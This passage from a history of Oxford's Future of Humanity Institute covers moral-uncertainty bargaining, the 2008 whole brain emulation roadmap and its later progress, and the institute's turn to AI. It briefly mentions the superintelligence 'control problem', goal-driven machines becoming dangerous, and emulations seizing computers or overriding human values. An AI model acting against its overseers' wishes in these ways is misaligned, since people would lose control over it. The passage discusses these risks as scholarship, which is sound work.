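They acknowledged that some problems remain unsolved. Suppose three theories are equally likely. One ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so Kira's choices between pairs would form a cycle. Separate votes can also produce a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. A single vote on everything Kira will ever do would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Political theorists also disagree about the best voting system, so a complete version of the model might require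 solving the problem of ideal government first.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the imagined debate with a formula from economics. For two theories with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it chooses the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where *u* is the value each theory gives the option and *d* is the value it would get if the talks failed. Suppose one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. If both theories get 0 when talks fail, the formula picks the compromise whenever the first theory's probability is between 30% and 70%.

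The formula gives definite answers, but they depend on *d*, the outcome if bargaining fails. The less a theory would lose from that outcome, the more the agreement favors it. Real negotiators usually have some idea of what will happen if they can't agree, but moral theories don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose *d*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared several choices and tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of adding up weighted scores.

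## How did the roadmap propose to copy a brain into software?

Bostrom's simulation argument assumes that a computer could one day do what a brain does. On 26 and 27 May 2007, FHI held a workshop in Oxford on how people might achieve whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to make software that behaves in essentially the same way. The experts came from fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007).

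Some of them had built or were building machines for the job. Bruce McCormick, of Texas A&M University, had developed a microscope that slices and photographs a whole mouse brain. Kenneth Hayworth was working at Harvard on a device that shaves brain tissue into very thin slices and collects them on a tape. Ralph Merkle had predicted in 1989 that a complete analysis of the brain's wiring was only a few decades away. Hanson, Ord, Roache and Shackel were associated with FHI.

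In *Scientists as Parrots*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that most of the dozen or so people at the workshop were scientists who scan and model brains, and that they were optimistic. But when someone suggested a joint statement on how soon emulation might be feasible, they worried that the phrase "whole brain emulation" would put off funding agencies and endanger their grants. Someone who appears to be Bostrom commented on the post that the workshop was meant to assess the technology, not to promote it, but Sandberg later counted the workshop as field-building.

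The organisers deliberately left out whether anyone should copy a brain into software, as well as the economic effects, the ethics, and whether a copy would be conscious or the same person as the original. FHI's researchers returned to the ethics and safety of emulation a few years later.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a 130-page "roadmap", combined a paper the two had circulated beforehand with the participants' suggestions. They dedicated it to McCormick, who had died in 2007. They followed the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs a technology nobody can yet build should list its untested assumptions and suggest experiments to check them. The rule helped with sceptical readers. A reviewer at Conscious Entities (*whole brain emulation*, 2008) found FHI's transhumanism off-putting but the roadmap "thorough and serious". Clow (*Doug Clow on the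 Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, 2010) also thought it serious, but stressed how speculative it was.

### Copying without understanding

An emulator is a program that lets a modern laptop run a game written for a 1980s console. Its programmer has to know what each instruction did on the old processor, but doesn't need to know how the game works. Sandberg and Bostrom thought something similar was true of brains. To emulate one, people would need a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If both were accurate, the emulation should be able to remember and think, even if nobody could explain how.

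The roadmap's approach still required some theory. Scientists would have to know which details matter before deciding what to scan, and how a brain behaves to tell whether a copy works. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to build an emulation. Biologists published a map of its 302-neuron nervous system in 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of how those neurons behave electrically.

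Terry Stewart, who worked on a brain model called Spaun, thought the roadmap's approach seemed right for copying a particular person. His own team wanted to understand the human brain, so they started with mathematical descriptions of what its regions do and used a program to convert these into networks of simulated neurons. He thought this method had a reasonable chance of producing results sooner. But it could not reproduce anyone's memories, because it didn't start with a particular person's brain.

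### Emulation and simulation

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces how the system does it. Suppose one program works out 12 × 12 by adding twelve twelves, and another looks up the answer in a stored table. The second program simulates the first because both print 144, but it doesn't emulate the first because its internal steps are different.

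To put this more exactly, let *x*(*t*) be the state of a system at time *t*, *I*(*t*) its input and *O*(*t*) its output. Then

x(t + 1) = f(I(t), x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule *f* determines how the state changes, and *g* determines what an observer sees. A model simulates the system if it starts in nearly the same state and gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the system if it also follows the same *f*, even if it labels the states differently.

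No model of a brain could meet this standard for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning a tiny initial error grows until the model and the original do different things. But real brains work despite being full of random noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this test, an emulation of a woman could choose a different lunch than she would have, as long as it was one she might have chosen.

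The roadmap also set out a series of increasingly difficult goals. A generic human emulation would behave and learn like a person, but not like anyone in particular. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. If it emulated an animal, people who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. The next three goals, which the roadmap mostly left aside, were an emulation that could do the original person's job, one that had conscious experiences, and one that counted as the same person.

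### The assumptions

One assumption behind the roadmap is that a computer can calculate what the brain does, or that anything it can't calculate makes no difference to behaviour. The reviewer at Conscious Entities doubted this. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. The reviewer suspected that people can sometimes see where a program is going without following it to the end, and that they grasp meanings in a similar way. But programs can detect many endless loops too, and nobody has shown that people can detect all of them. The reviewer admitted that the case was impressionistic and could not say what a detailed simulation would miss.

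A more worrying assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is that below some level of detail, the small parts affect the large ones only in ways that a simpler rule can capture. The reviewer gave the example of a car, which engineers can model with pistons and cylinders while ignoring molecules. In turbulent water, however, the smallest swirls affect the largest, so a model that leaves them out gives wrong results. If brains are like turbulent water, whole brain emulation is probably infeasible.

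Sandberg and Bostrom thought a model might be able to replace the chemistry of the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, with a rule for how strong the signal is and how its strength changes. They cited an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision. That suggests a model can't average over groups of neurons, but it doesn't rule out simplifying at some smaller scale.

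They also assumed that scientists can understand the parts at that scale well enough to model them, that a practical computer can run the model, and that the model needs to include only the brain and some of the body. They didn't need the simulation argument's assumption that a program could have experiences, because an emulation could behave correctly without having any.

Sandberg and Bostrom assessed about a dozen features of the brain that might complicate emulation. They thought it very likely that an emulation would need to include chemical signals that nobody had yet discovered, but expected these to be no harder to model than the known ones. An emulation might also need to include glia, the cells that surround and support neurons, which would increase the storage required at least tenfold. They considered it very unlikely that the brain is a quantum computer. The physicist Max Tegmark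 had calculated that the necessary quantum states would break down within a ten-trillionth of a second, far too quickly to affect neurons.

### How much detail?

Fiala, another of the workshop's participants, proposed a scale of levels that the roadmap adopts with some changes. From level 4 to level 9, each level includes everything in the one above it in the table:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
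|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in traditional AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | What each region does and how the regions connect |
| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | When neurons fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane |
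| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active the genes are |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where these structures are inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of every molecule |
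| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

A model at the top of the table needs relatively little computing power, but its makers have to understand what whole brain regions do. Further down, the physics is simpler but the amount of calculation becomes enormous.

In an informal poll, most participants thought that somewhere from level 4 to level 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought that the earliest emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, after which researchers could learn what to leave out and work mainly at levels 4 and 5. The poll is weak evidence about the brain, because it covered only about a dozen people, most of whom hoped emulation would work. Sandberg and Bostrom used it to decide which levels to estimate requirements for.

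### Scanning

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first scans to destroy the brain, because the prospects for scanning a living one looked poor. Water molecules drift inside living tissue, which stops magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) from showing anything much smaller than 7.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, or 150 times smaller. The brain also moves with every heartbeat. Technicians would instead take the brain soon after death, or from frozen storage, then preserve it, cut it up and photograph the pieces.

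Following a fibre 50 nanometres wide required images with a resolution of about 5 nanometres. Ordinary light microscopes can't resolve details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but electron microscopes were already achieving 5 nanometres. Some of these microscopes shave a layer off a block of tissue, photograph the newly exposed surface, and repeat. This is reliable, but the next cut destroys each layer, so the operator has only one chance to photograph it.

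Hayworth's device keeps the slices it cuts from a block of tissue. The block turns on an axle, and a diamond knife shaves off one slice per turn. Each slice floats onto a strip of plastic tape, which researchers can stain, photograph and return to later. They can therefore look over the whole tape at low resolution, pick out a neuron and photograph only its branches in full detail.

The workshop's consensus was that each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, should measure 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Its volume is then 1,250 cubic nanometres, or 1.25 × 10⁻²⁴ cubic metres. A brain of 1.4 litres is 1.4 × 10⁻³ cubic metres, so a full scan contains

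(1.4 × 10⁻³) / (1.25 × 10⁻²⁴) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels.

An electron beam that recorded a million voxels a second would need about 35 million years. Sandberg and Bostrom reduced this in two ways. They assumed that only a tenth of the brain would need the finest resolution. They also noted that chip manufacturers were paying for research on microscope-like machines with many beams, because such beams can draw very small circuits. With 1,000 microscopes of 1,000 beams each, the time falls to

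(1.1 × 10²⁰) / (1,000 × 1,000 × 10⁶) = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about three and a half years. Slicing the brain would take as long again, even with 1,000 machines running at ten times the speed of Hayworth's. The largest piece his device had cut was 0.1 cubic millimetres, about a 14-millionth of a brain.

The blog post *David Matthewman on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* quotes two objections. The first is that scanning a whole brain in such detail was impossible and that nobody knew how to overcome the limits, many of which came from the wavelength used for scanning. Wavelength does limit scanning with light, but electrons have much shorter wavelengths, so the remaining difficulties were mainly speed and handling tissue. The second objection is that the roadmap offers no way to read the state of the neurons.

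Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that a dead brain's electrical activity would be lost, and they expected the emulation to wake with no memory of the time just before the scan. They pointed out that people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had stopped for a while, so memories and personality must survive in the brain's structure. This is good evidence, but it doesn't show that an electron microscope can detect the relevant structure.

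### Translation

Software would then have to turn the scanned images into a working model. It would line up the slices, correct distortions, fill in damaged patches, and trace each cell's membrane from one slice to the next. People still did most of the tracing by hand, which took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, one person would need at least 160 billion years to trace the 1.4 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres in a brain. Mistakes also spread, because if the software loses a long fibre at the edge of a block, it may connect it to the wrong cell on the other side.

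Storage was another difficulty, because the images of one brain would fill about a billion terabytes even after compression. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed either processing the images as they came in and keeping only the traced cells, or keeping the brain slices and photographing them again when necessary.

Once the software has traced the cells, it has to find the synapses and work out what each one does. Their shape gives some clues. Most synapses in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have a thick dark patch on the receiving side and mainly excite the next neuron. Those with a thin patch appear to inhibit it. Some synapses are "silent" and do nothing until the right stimulation activates them, but they look just like active ones under an electron microscope. A chemical stain could probably tell them apart by marking a particular receptor. In a new method called array tomography, researchers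 stain a slice, photograph it, wash it and repeat with another stain, then image it with an electron microscope.

A model also needs numbers for each neuron and synapse, such as how strong a signal is and how quickly it fades with repeated use. Neuroscientists normally measure these by stimulating living cells, which nobody can do with preserved tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom called getting these numbers from preserved tissue the hardest and least understood part of the work. They suggested a test in which a team could scan a piece of nervous system whose behaviour scientists had already measured, predict that behaviour from the images alone, and compare the prediction with the measurements.

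### Simulation

Scientists have been able to calculate how a neuron fires since 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve. At the time, calculating one pulse took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. Modern simulations divide each neuron into short compartments, treat each as a small electrical circuit, and calculate how current flows between them.

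Simpler equations may do nearly as well. By one estimate, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations to simulate a thousandth of a second of a neuron's activity, while a 2003 model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and reproduces at least as many kinds of firing behaviour. But Izhikevich's model treats the neuron as a single point, and real neurons seem to do some of their processing in their branches.

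One of the largest detailed simulations so far, run on an IBM supercomputer in 2006, had 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses and took 99 minutes to simulate one second. None of the large models used scans of a real brain; their makers chose typical values and added random variation. The models therefore show that computers could handle networks of that size, but not that anyone could copy a brain.

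An emulation also needs a body and an environment, because people deprived of sensation begin to think and perceive less well within days. The body could be a robot or a virtual one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating all the muscles in detail would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and that simulating convincing surroundings would take several times as many. Video-game software might be enough for early tests. The spinal cord could cause more trouble, since it also learns. An emulation might spend months relearning how to move if it had a generic cord instead of its own.

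### Computing power and dates

The roadmap assumes about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each. If a level 4 model updates every synapse 1,000 times a second, it needs

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10³ = 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The roadmap's table gives a total of 10¹⁸, which allows only one operation per update, but it lists ten operations per update, which would make the total 10¹⁹. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that all these figures were rough.

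At level 5, the model has about 10¹⁵ compartments. Each takes 1,000 operations per step, and the model runs 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and tracks 100 substances in each, which raises the total to 10²⁵.

To turn these figures into dates, Sandberg and Bostrom asked when $1 million would buy a computer powerful enough to run the model as fast as a real brain. They assumed that prices would keep falling at their recent rate. The computing power that a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the trend for supercomputers, and every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers.

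| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The supercomputer dates seem to be mistaken, because they imply that $1 million already bought 10¹⁵ operations per second in 2008. The fastest computer of that year, Roadrunner at Los Alamos, reached that speed, but elsewhere the roadmap gives its price as about $100 million. At that rate, $1 million bought only 10¹³ operations per second, and the three dates should be roughly 2026, 2041 and 2052. The printed dates fit a project that can spend $100 million on its computer.

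Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. Even on the slower trend, a project with $1 billion to spend would just make it, in 2049 instead of 2068. These dates are for hardware alone and don't account for how long it will take to learn to read a synapse's strength from a picture.

The roadmap proposed that researchers practise on animals first, starting with a roundworm and moving to an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal before a human. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a person, so if supercomputers kept improving on trend, a mouse emulation could come 11 years before a human one. Researchers could also test memory directly by training a snail before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation had kept the training.

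How suddenly human emulation arrives would depend on which technology is ready last. If it is computing power, people will see emulations of steadily more complex animals and have years to prepare. If it is the interpretation of scans, powerful computers will already exist, and the step from simple animals to humans could be short. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main limits to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. That seems optimistic, since they also noted that extra funding can easily buy more microscopes and processors but does less to speed up the neuroscience needed to interpret scans.

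## Is brain emulation safe, and how has the roadmap held up?

Between 2010 and 2014, FHI's researchers and their collaborators studied the safety and ethics of emulation. An emulated person would be a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computers could run a thousand copies of her, speed her up or delete her. How much this would change the world depends partly on how much computing power exists when the first emulation works.

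Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI before 2060. They doubted that hardware alone was enough. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) noted that computers had become about a billion times more powerful since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but machine intelligence had not advanced as radically. Progress seemed to depend on rare insights, which extra researchers don't produce much faster.

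The later the software arrives, the more copies of it the available hardware can run. Suppose the first human-level program needs a $1 billion computer, and the price of computing halves every two years. If the program is ready today, $1 billion buys enough computing to run one copy. If it takes another 20 years, the price will have halved ten times, and the same money will buy enough to run 1,024 copies at once. Shulman and Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". They concluded that an early breakthrough would probably have gradual effects, while a late one would probably have sudden effects and leave little time to prepare.

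Sandberg thought early emulation might avoid the sudden case, because money can speed up work on scanning. He admitted that the neuroscience might still come last, which would give emulations an overhang of their own.

### Stolen computers and stolen minds

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (submitted in 2013, published in 2014), Eckersley and Sandberg also concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower. More tentatively, they suggested scanning many brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, so that the first emulations would be a larger group. The two recommendations can conflict, because computers have longer to improve if understanding comes last.

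They argued that much of the danger depends on computer security. Emulations need processor time to run and to copy themselves. If owners can protect their machines, emulations have to rent that time, and their numbers grow only as fast as someone will pay for it. If hackers can easily take over other people's machines, a hostile group could quickly run a large workforce or army of copies on them. A thief could also copy an emulated engineer and force the copies to work.

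Their view of openness also depended on computer security. Publishing the methods and code would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They leaned towards openness, a judgement that depends heavily on how well defenders can keep up with attackers.

### A safer route than designed AI?

The main attraction of emulation is that a copied mind would already have human values. A faithful emulation of a kind person would start out kind, whereas the designers of an AI have to find a way to give it good values. Sandberg thought this gave emulation an advantage over AI.

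The advantage may not last. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation might help people build safe AI but was "not a stable resting point". *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (Shulman 2010) described how competition could favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could override everyone else's values, though their ability to cooperate might also help solve global problems. Even a faithful emulation would have human faults, which would matter more in someone who could run thousands of copies of herself.

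*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection. It accepts that a complete human emulation would be very useful, but argues that researchers will learn to copy parts of the brain long before they can copy all of it. AI developers could then use those parts to build powerful systems that lack human values. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem does harm, and a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

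Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene had considered this worry and thought that emulation research might not help AI much, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. A project that copies a brain without understanding it reveals few principles of intelligence. This is a fair reply for work that only maps wiring, which the critical essay also objects to less. It is weaker if researchers use machine learning to fill in what their scans miss, because they would be training for performance, and the result could become more capable but less like the person they scanned.

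The objection has lost force because AI developers made progress without waiting for advances in neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. But the hope of achieving emulation before advanced AI has faded for the same reason. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, held a workshop in Oxford on whether faster work on emulation could reduce the danger from AI. Human emulation was then still decades away by most estimates.

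### Emulated mice and emulated people

Anyone following the roadmap would emulate many animals before the first human, and many of the early attempts would go wrong. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, so in *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy: researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same experiences as the original and treat it accordingly. If an experiment would require a painkiller for a living mouse, the emulated mouse should get a simulated one. This precaution takes little effort, while wrongly assuming that emulations can't suffer could lead to a great deal of suffering, since software is so easy to copy.

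In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg pointed out that a human emulation might have rights and yet lead a life "not worth experiencing", or be unable to say what it wanted. Its makers would have to decide whether to switch it off or store it indefinitely. If stored, it might be repaired later, an option doctors don't have with a dying patient.

### A model of arrival dates

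Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate when emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the results. In each run, Sandberg's model drew:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the roadmap's electrophysiology level
- a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future curve for the price of computing, fitted to past data and levelling off eventually
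- a year within the next three decades when large-scale research begins
- the time needed to develop scanning, typically about ten years
- the time needed to learn to interpret scans, which was much more uncertain

Emulation arrives when the last requirement is met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

If one run gives 2045 for hardware, 2035 for scanning and 2050 for neuroscience, the answer is 2050.

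Across 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When neuroscience came last, the overhang was sometimes so large that $1 million could run billions of emulations.

These dates exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough for emulation. Counting those runs as failures moves the date by which half of all runs succeed to roughly the early 2070s. The model also assumes that emulation is possible in principle, an assumption Sandberg examined in a separate paper.

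Sandberg called the model largely a combination of his own guesses and advised taking it with "a great deal of salt". When he tried other assumptions about computing, an older set of price data gave a median of 2059, but more than half the runs never succeeded. A plain exponential curve gave 2115. He wrote that such changes did not drastically alter the conclusions, but the exponential curve moved the date by 51 years, nearly twice the width of the model's central range. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

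### The maps since 2008

The best account of what has happened since the roadmap is by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Many more work on connectomes, which are maps of a nervous system's neurons and synapses. By autumn 2025 the main ones were:

| Animal | Part mapped | Neurons | Progress |
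|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | Nervous system | About 300 | About ten individuals |
| Fruit fly, adult female | Brain | About 140,000 | Complete and checked, 2024 |
| Fruit fly, adult male | Brain and nerve cord | About 166,000 | Complete and checked, 2025 |
| Zebrafish larva | Brain | About 100,000 | Imaged and traced by software, checking under way |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 120,000 | Published 2025, mostly unchecked |
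| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells | Published 2024, 104 cells checked |

The fly maps are a success for the roadmap, which placed an insect or snail second in its sequence of animals. Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The mouse sample contains 523 million synapses but is only 0.2% of the brain. A project led by the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres next.

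### Running a fly and a worm

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's connectome into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They used simple neurons, which add up incoming signals and fire at a threshold, and gave every synapse the same basic strength. They adjusted that strength until stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends its mouthparts. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming.

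That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal. But the researchers chose circuits that biologists already understood well. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated. It also leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and most effects of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

The worm is the more embarrassing case, because its wiring diagram is decades older. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, has 136 neurons and a simulated body that wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. It can't learn and reproduces only a small part of a worm's behaviour.

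One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out many of the signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in living worms and measured the effects on others, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses. No worm simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey includes neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry many of these messages. The roadmap predicted that undiscovered chemical signals would be no harder to model than known ones, but in the worm even the known ones have been hard to measure.

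Some of this difficulty may be specific to worms. Most of their neurons don't fire in sharp pulses as ours do, and they rely unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. The fly model's success with much cruder simulated neurons supports this more hopeful view. Nobody yet knows how much detail about glia an emulation of any species needs.

Researchers have also run networks as large as a human brain. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at least 65 times slower than real time. They estimated the connections from ordinary brain scans, so the network doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain.

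### The projections, one by one

Computing power per dollar has followed the slower of the roadmap's two trends. In 2008, $1 million bought about 10¹³ operations per second at Roadrunner's price. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and cost around $600 million, or 2.9 × 10¹⁵ per $1 million. That is a 290-fold improvement in 16 years, or tenfold every 6.5 years, compared with tenfold every 6.4 years on the slower trend. At the observed rate, $1 million will buy enough speed for a spiking model of the human brain in about 2040, close to the later of the roadmap's two dates, 2019 and 2042.

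Sandberg and Bostrom wrongly expected memory to be less of a problem than speed. El Capitan is already fast enough for their spiking model, but its 5.4 million gigabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8 million they thought necessary. Moving data between chips is another bottleneck. The 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation running in real time would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end GPUs, mostly to hold the state of its synapses. At 20,000 GPUs per emulation, all the AI chips forecast to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations.

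Scanning is slower than the roadmap assumed. Its plan would have taken a single microscope about 3,500 years, while the memo estimates 190,000 years for a current electron microscope. The roadmap assumed that only a tenth of the brain needs the finest resolution, which accounts for about a tenfold difference. The rest arises because current machines are about five times slower than it assumed. One promising alternative is expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue with a gel until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It can also show which proteins are present, which electron microscopes mostly can't.

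Tracing neurons has improved the most. The cost of reconstructing and checking one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At that price, a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. Better software is quickly reducing the share of this work that people have to do.

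Parameter estimation, which the roadmap called the hardest part, has advanced least. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a preserved synapse how it behaved in life. Recordings help, but no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and a model can produce the same activity with different settings. The test that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, predicting a circuit's measured behaviour from its images, is now becoming practical. The team that mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex had first recorded its neurons in the living animal, and another team is mapping a zebrafish whose brain activity it has already recorded.

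Learning is harder still. Most of today's models keep their synapses fixed, so they can't form lasting memories. Scientists would like to watch synapses in a living brain to find the rules by which they change over hours and days, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. If an emulation had these rules slightly wrong, it might start as the right person and slowly become someone else. According to the memo, such small errors could matter a great deal, since drugs and lost sleep can alter memory and mood through the same chemistry.

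Machine learning produced highly capable AI first, using networks only loosely inspired by the brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts human emulation a few decades away. Advanced AI could shorten that by doing the tracing and much of the modelling, but someone would still have to slice, stain and photograph a brain, and test the whole process on mice first. The memo estimates that this would take at least six months to a year, even with a superintelligence directing the work.

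## Why did the institute turn to artificial intelligence?

FHI's members worried about AI long before they did much research on it. In a paper he wrote in 1997, Bostrom estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. In 2002 he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among existential risks. But in its first few years the institute published mainly on human enhancement, catastrophic risk and brain emulation.

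The institute turned to AI because of a book that Bostrom began writing in 2009. He meant it to cover existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, the dangers of a machine that could improve itself turned out to be a much deeper and wider subject than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became a long research project and then a book of its own, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

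While Bostrom was writing, a study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI) met at FHI to discuss his drafts. AGI means a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work rather than a single task such as chess. Members turned some of the discussions into papers of their own. FHI also hired Armstrong and Dewey for technical work on AI safety. In 2010, the year before he joined, Armstrong had written a report for FHI on controlling an AI.

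Ough connects the change with the end of the "AI winter", a long period of slow progress and low funding, and with new advances in machine learning. These developments probably strengthened FHI's interest more than they caused it, because Bostrom had already written well over 100 pages by January 2011, and the image-recognition result that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously came only in the autumn of 2012. It also helped that the work on enhancement was ending and that, from 2011, the Martin School's technology programme gave FHI money it could spend on AI.

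### The conferences

The Future of Humanity Institute held its first conference with an explicit focus on AI, Winter Intelligence, in January 2011, though the four-day programme also covered other subjects. The first day was about a philosopher's book on the unity of consciousness. On the second day, speakers discussed intelligence in groups and emotions as well as in machines.

The third day was about the future of machine intelligence. Bostrom spoke on the "control problem", the problem of how to keep a superintelligence from acting against people's wishes. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had recently co-founded DeepMind, spoke next on how to build AGI by combining neuroscience with machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky ended the day with a talk called "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple". On the fourth day, participants in a workshop at the Ashmolean Museum discussed about 125 pages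 of Bostrom's manuscript, which everyone had to read in advance.

In December 2012, FHI hosted AGI-12, the annual conference of researchers who wanted AI research to return to its original goal of general intelligence. Immediately afterwards, it held its own two-day conference, AGI Impacts. The call for papers, reproduced in *AGI impacts conference in Oxford in December*, billed this as the first conference on the impacts and risks of AGI. The Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit working on AI risk, offered a prize.

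Vincent Müller organised the academic side with Bostrom. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial for the published papers, Müller (2014) reports that most of the AGI-12 participants stayed for the second event. This mattered because many of them were trying to build the systems that worried FHI. The organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave a keynote on trust, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one on how a harmless-looking goal, such as winning at chess, could make a machine dangerous. Müller dropped "impacts" from the collection's title because the submissions dealt much more with risks than with other effects.

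Müller also doubted whether rigorous work on the subject was possible yet. Most proposals for safety assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, but it might take a quite different form. He warned that the field could end up looking like "theological speculation", though he thought cautious progress was better than none.

The technology programme co-hosted the third conference, Philosophy and Theory of AI, in September 2013. According to Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence's *Programme* (2013), Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, opened it with a talk on rationality and intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett closed it by asking what kind of computers brains might be. Most of the talks were about computation, consciousness and the role of the body in thought, and few were about danger, so the event did more to bring FHI into contact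 with established academics than to advance its work on risk. It also gave Müller a chance to present a poll he and Bostrom had just completed.

### When did experts expect human-level AI?

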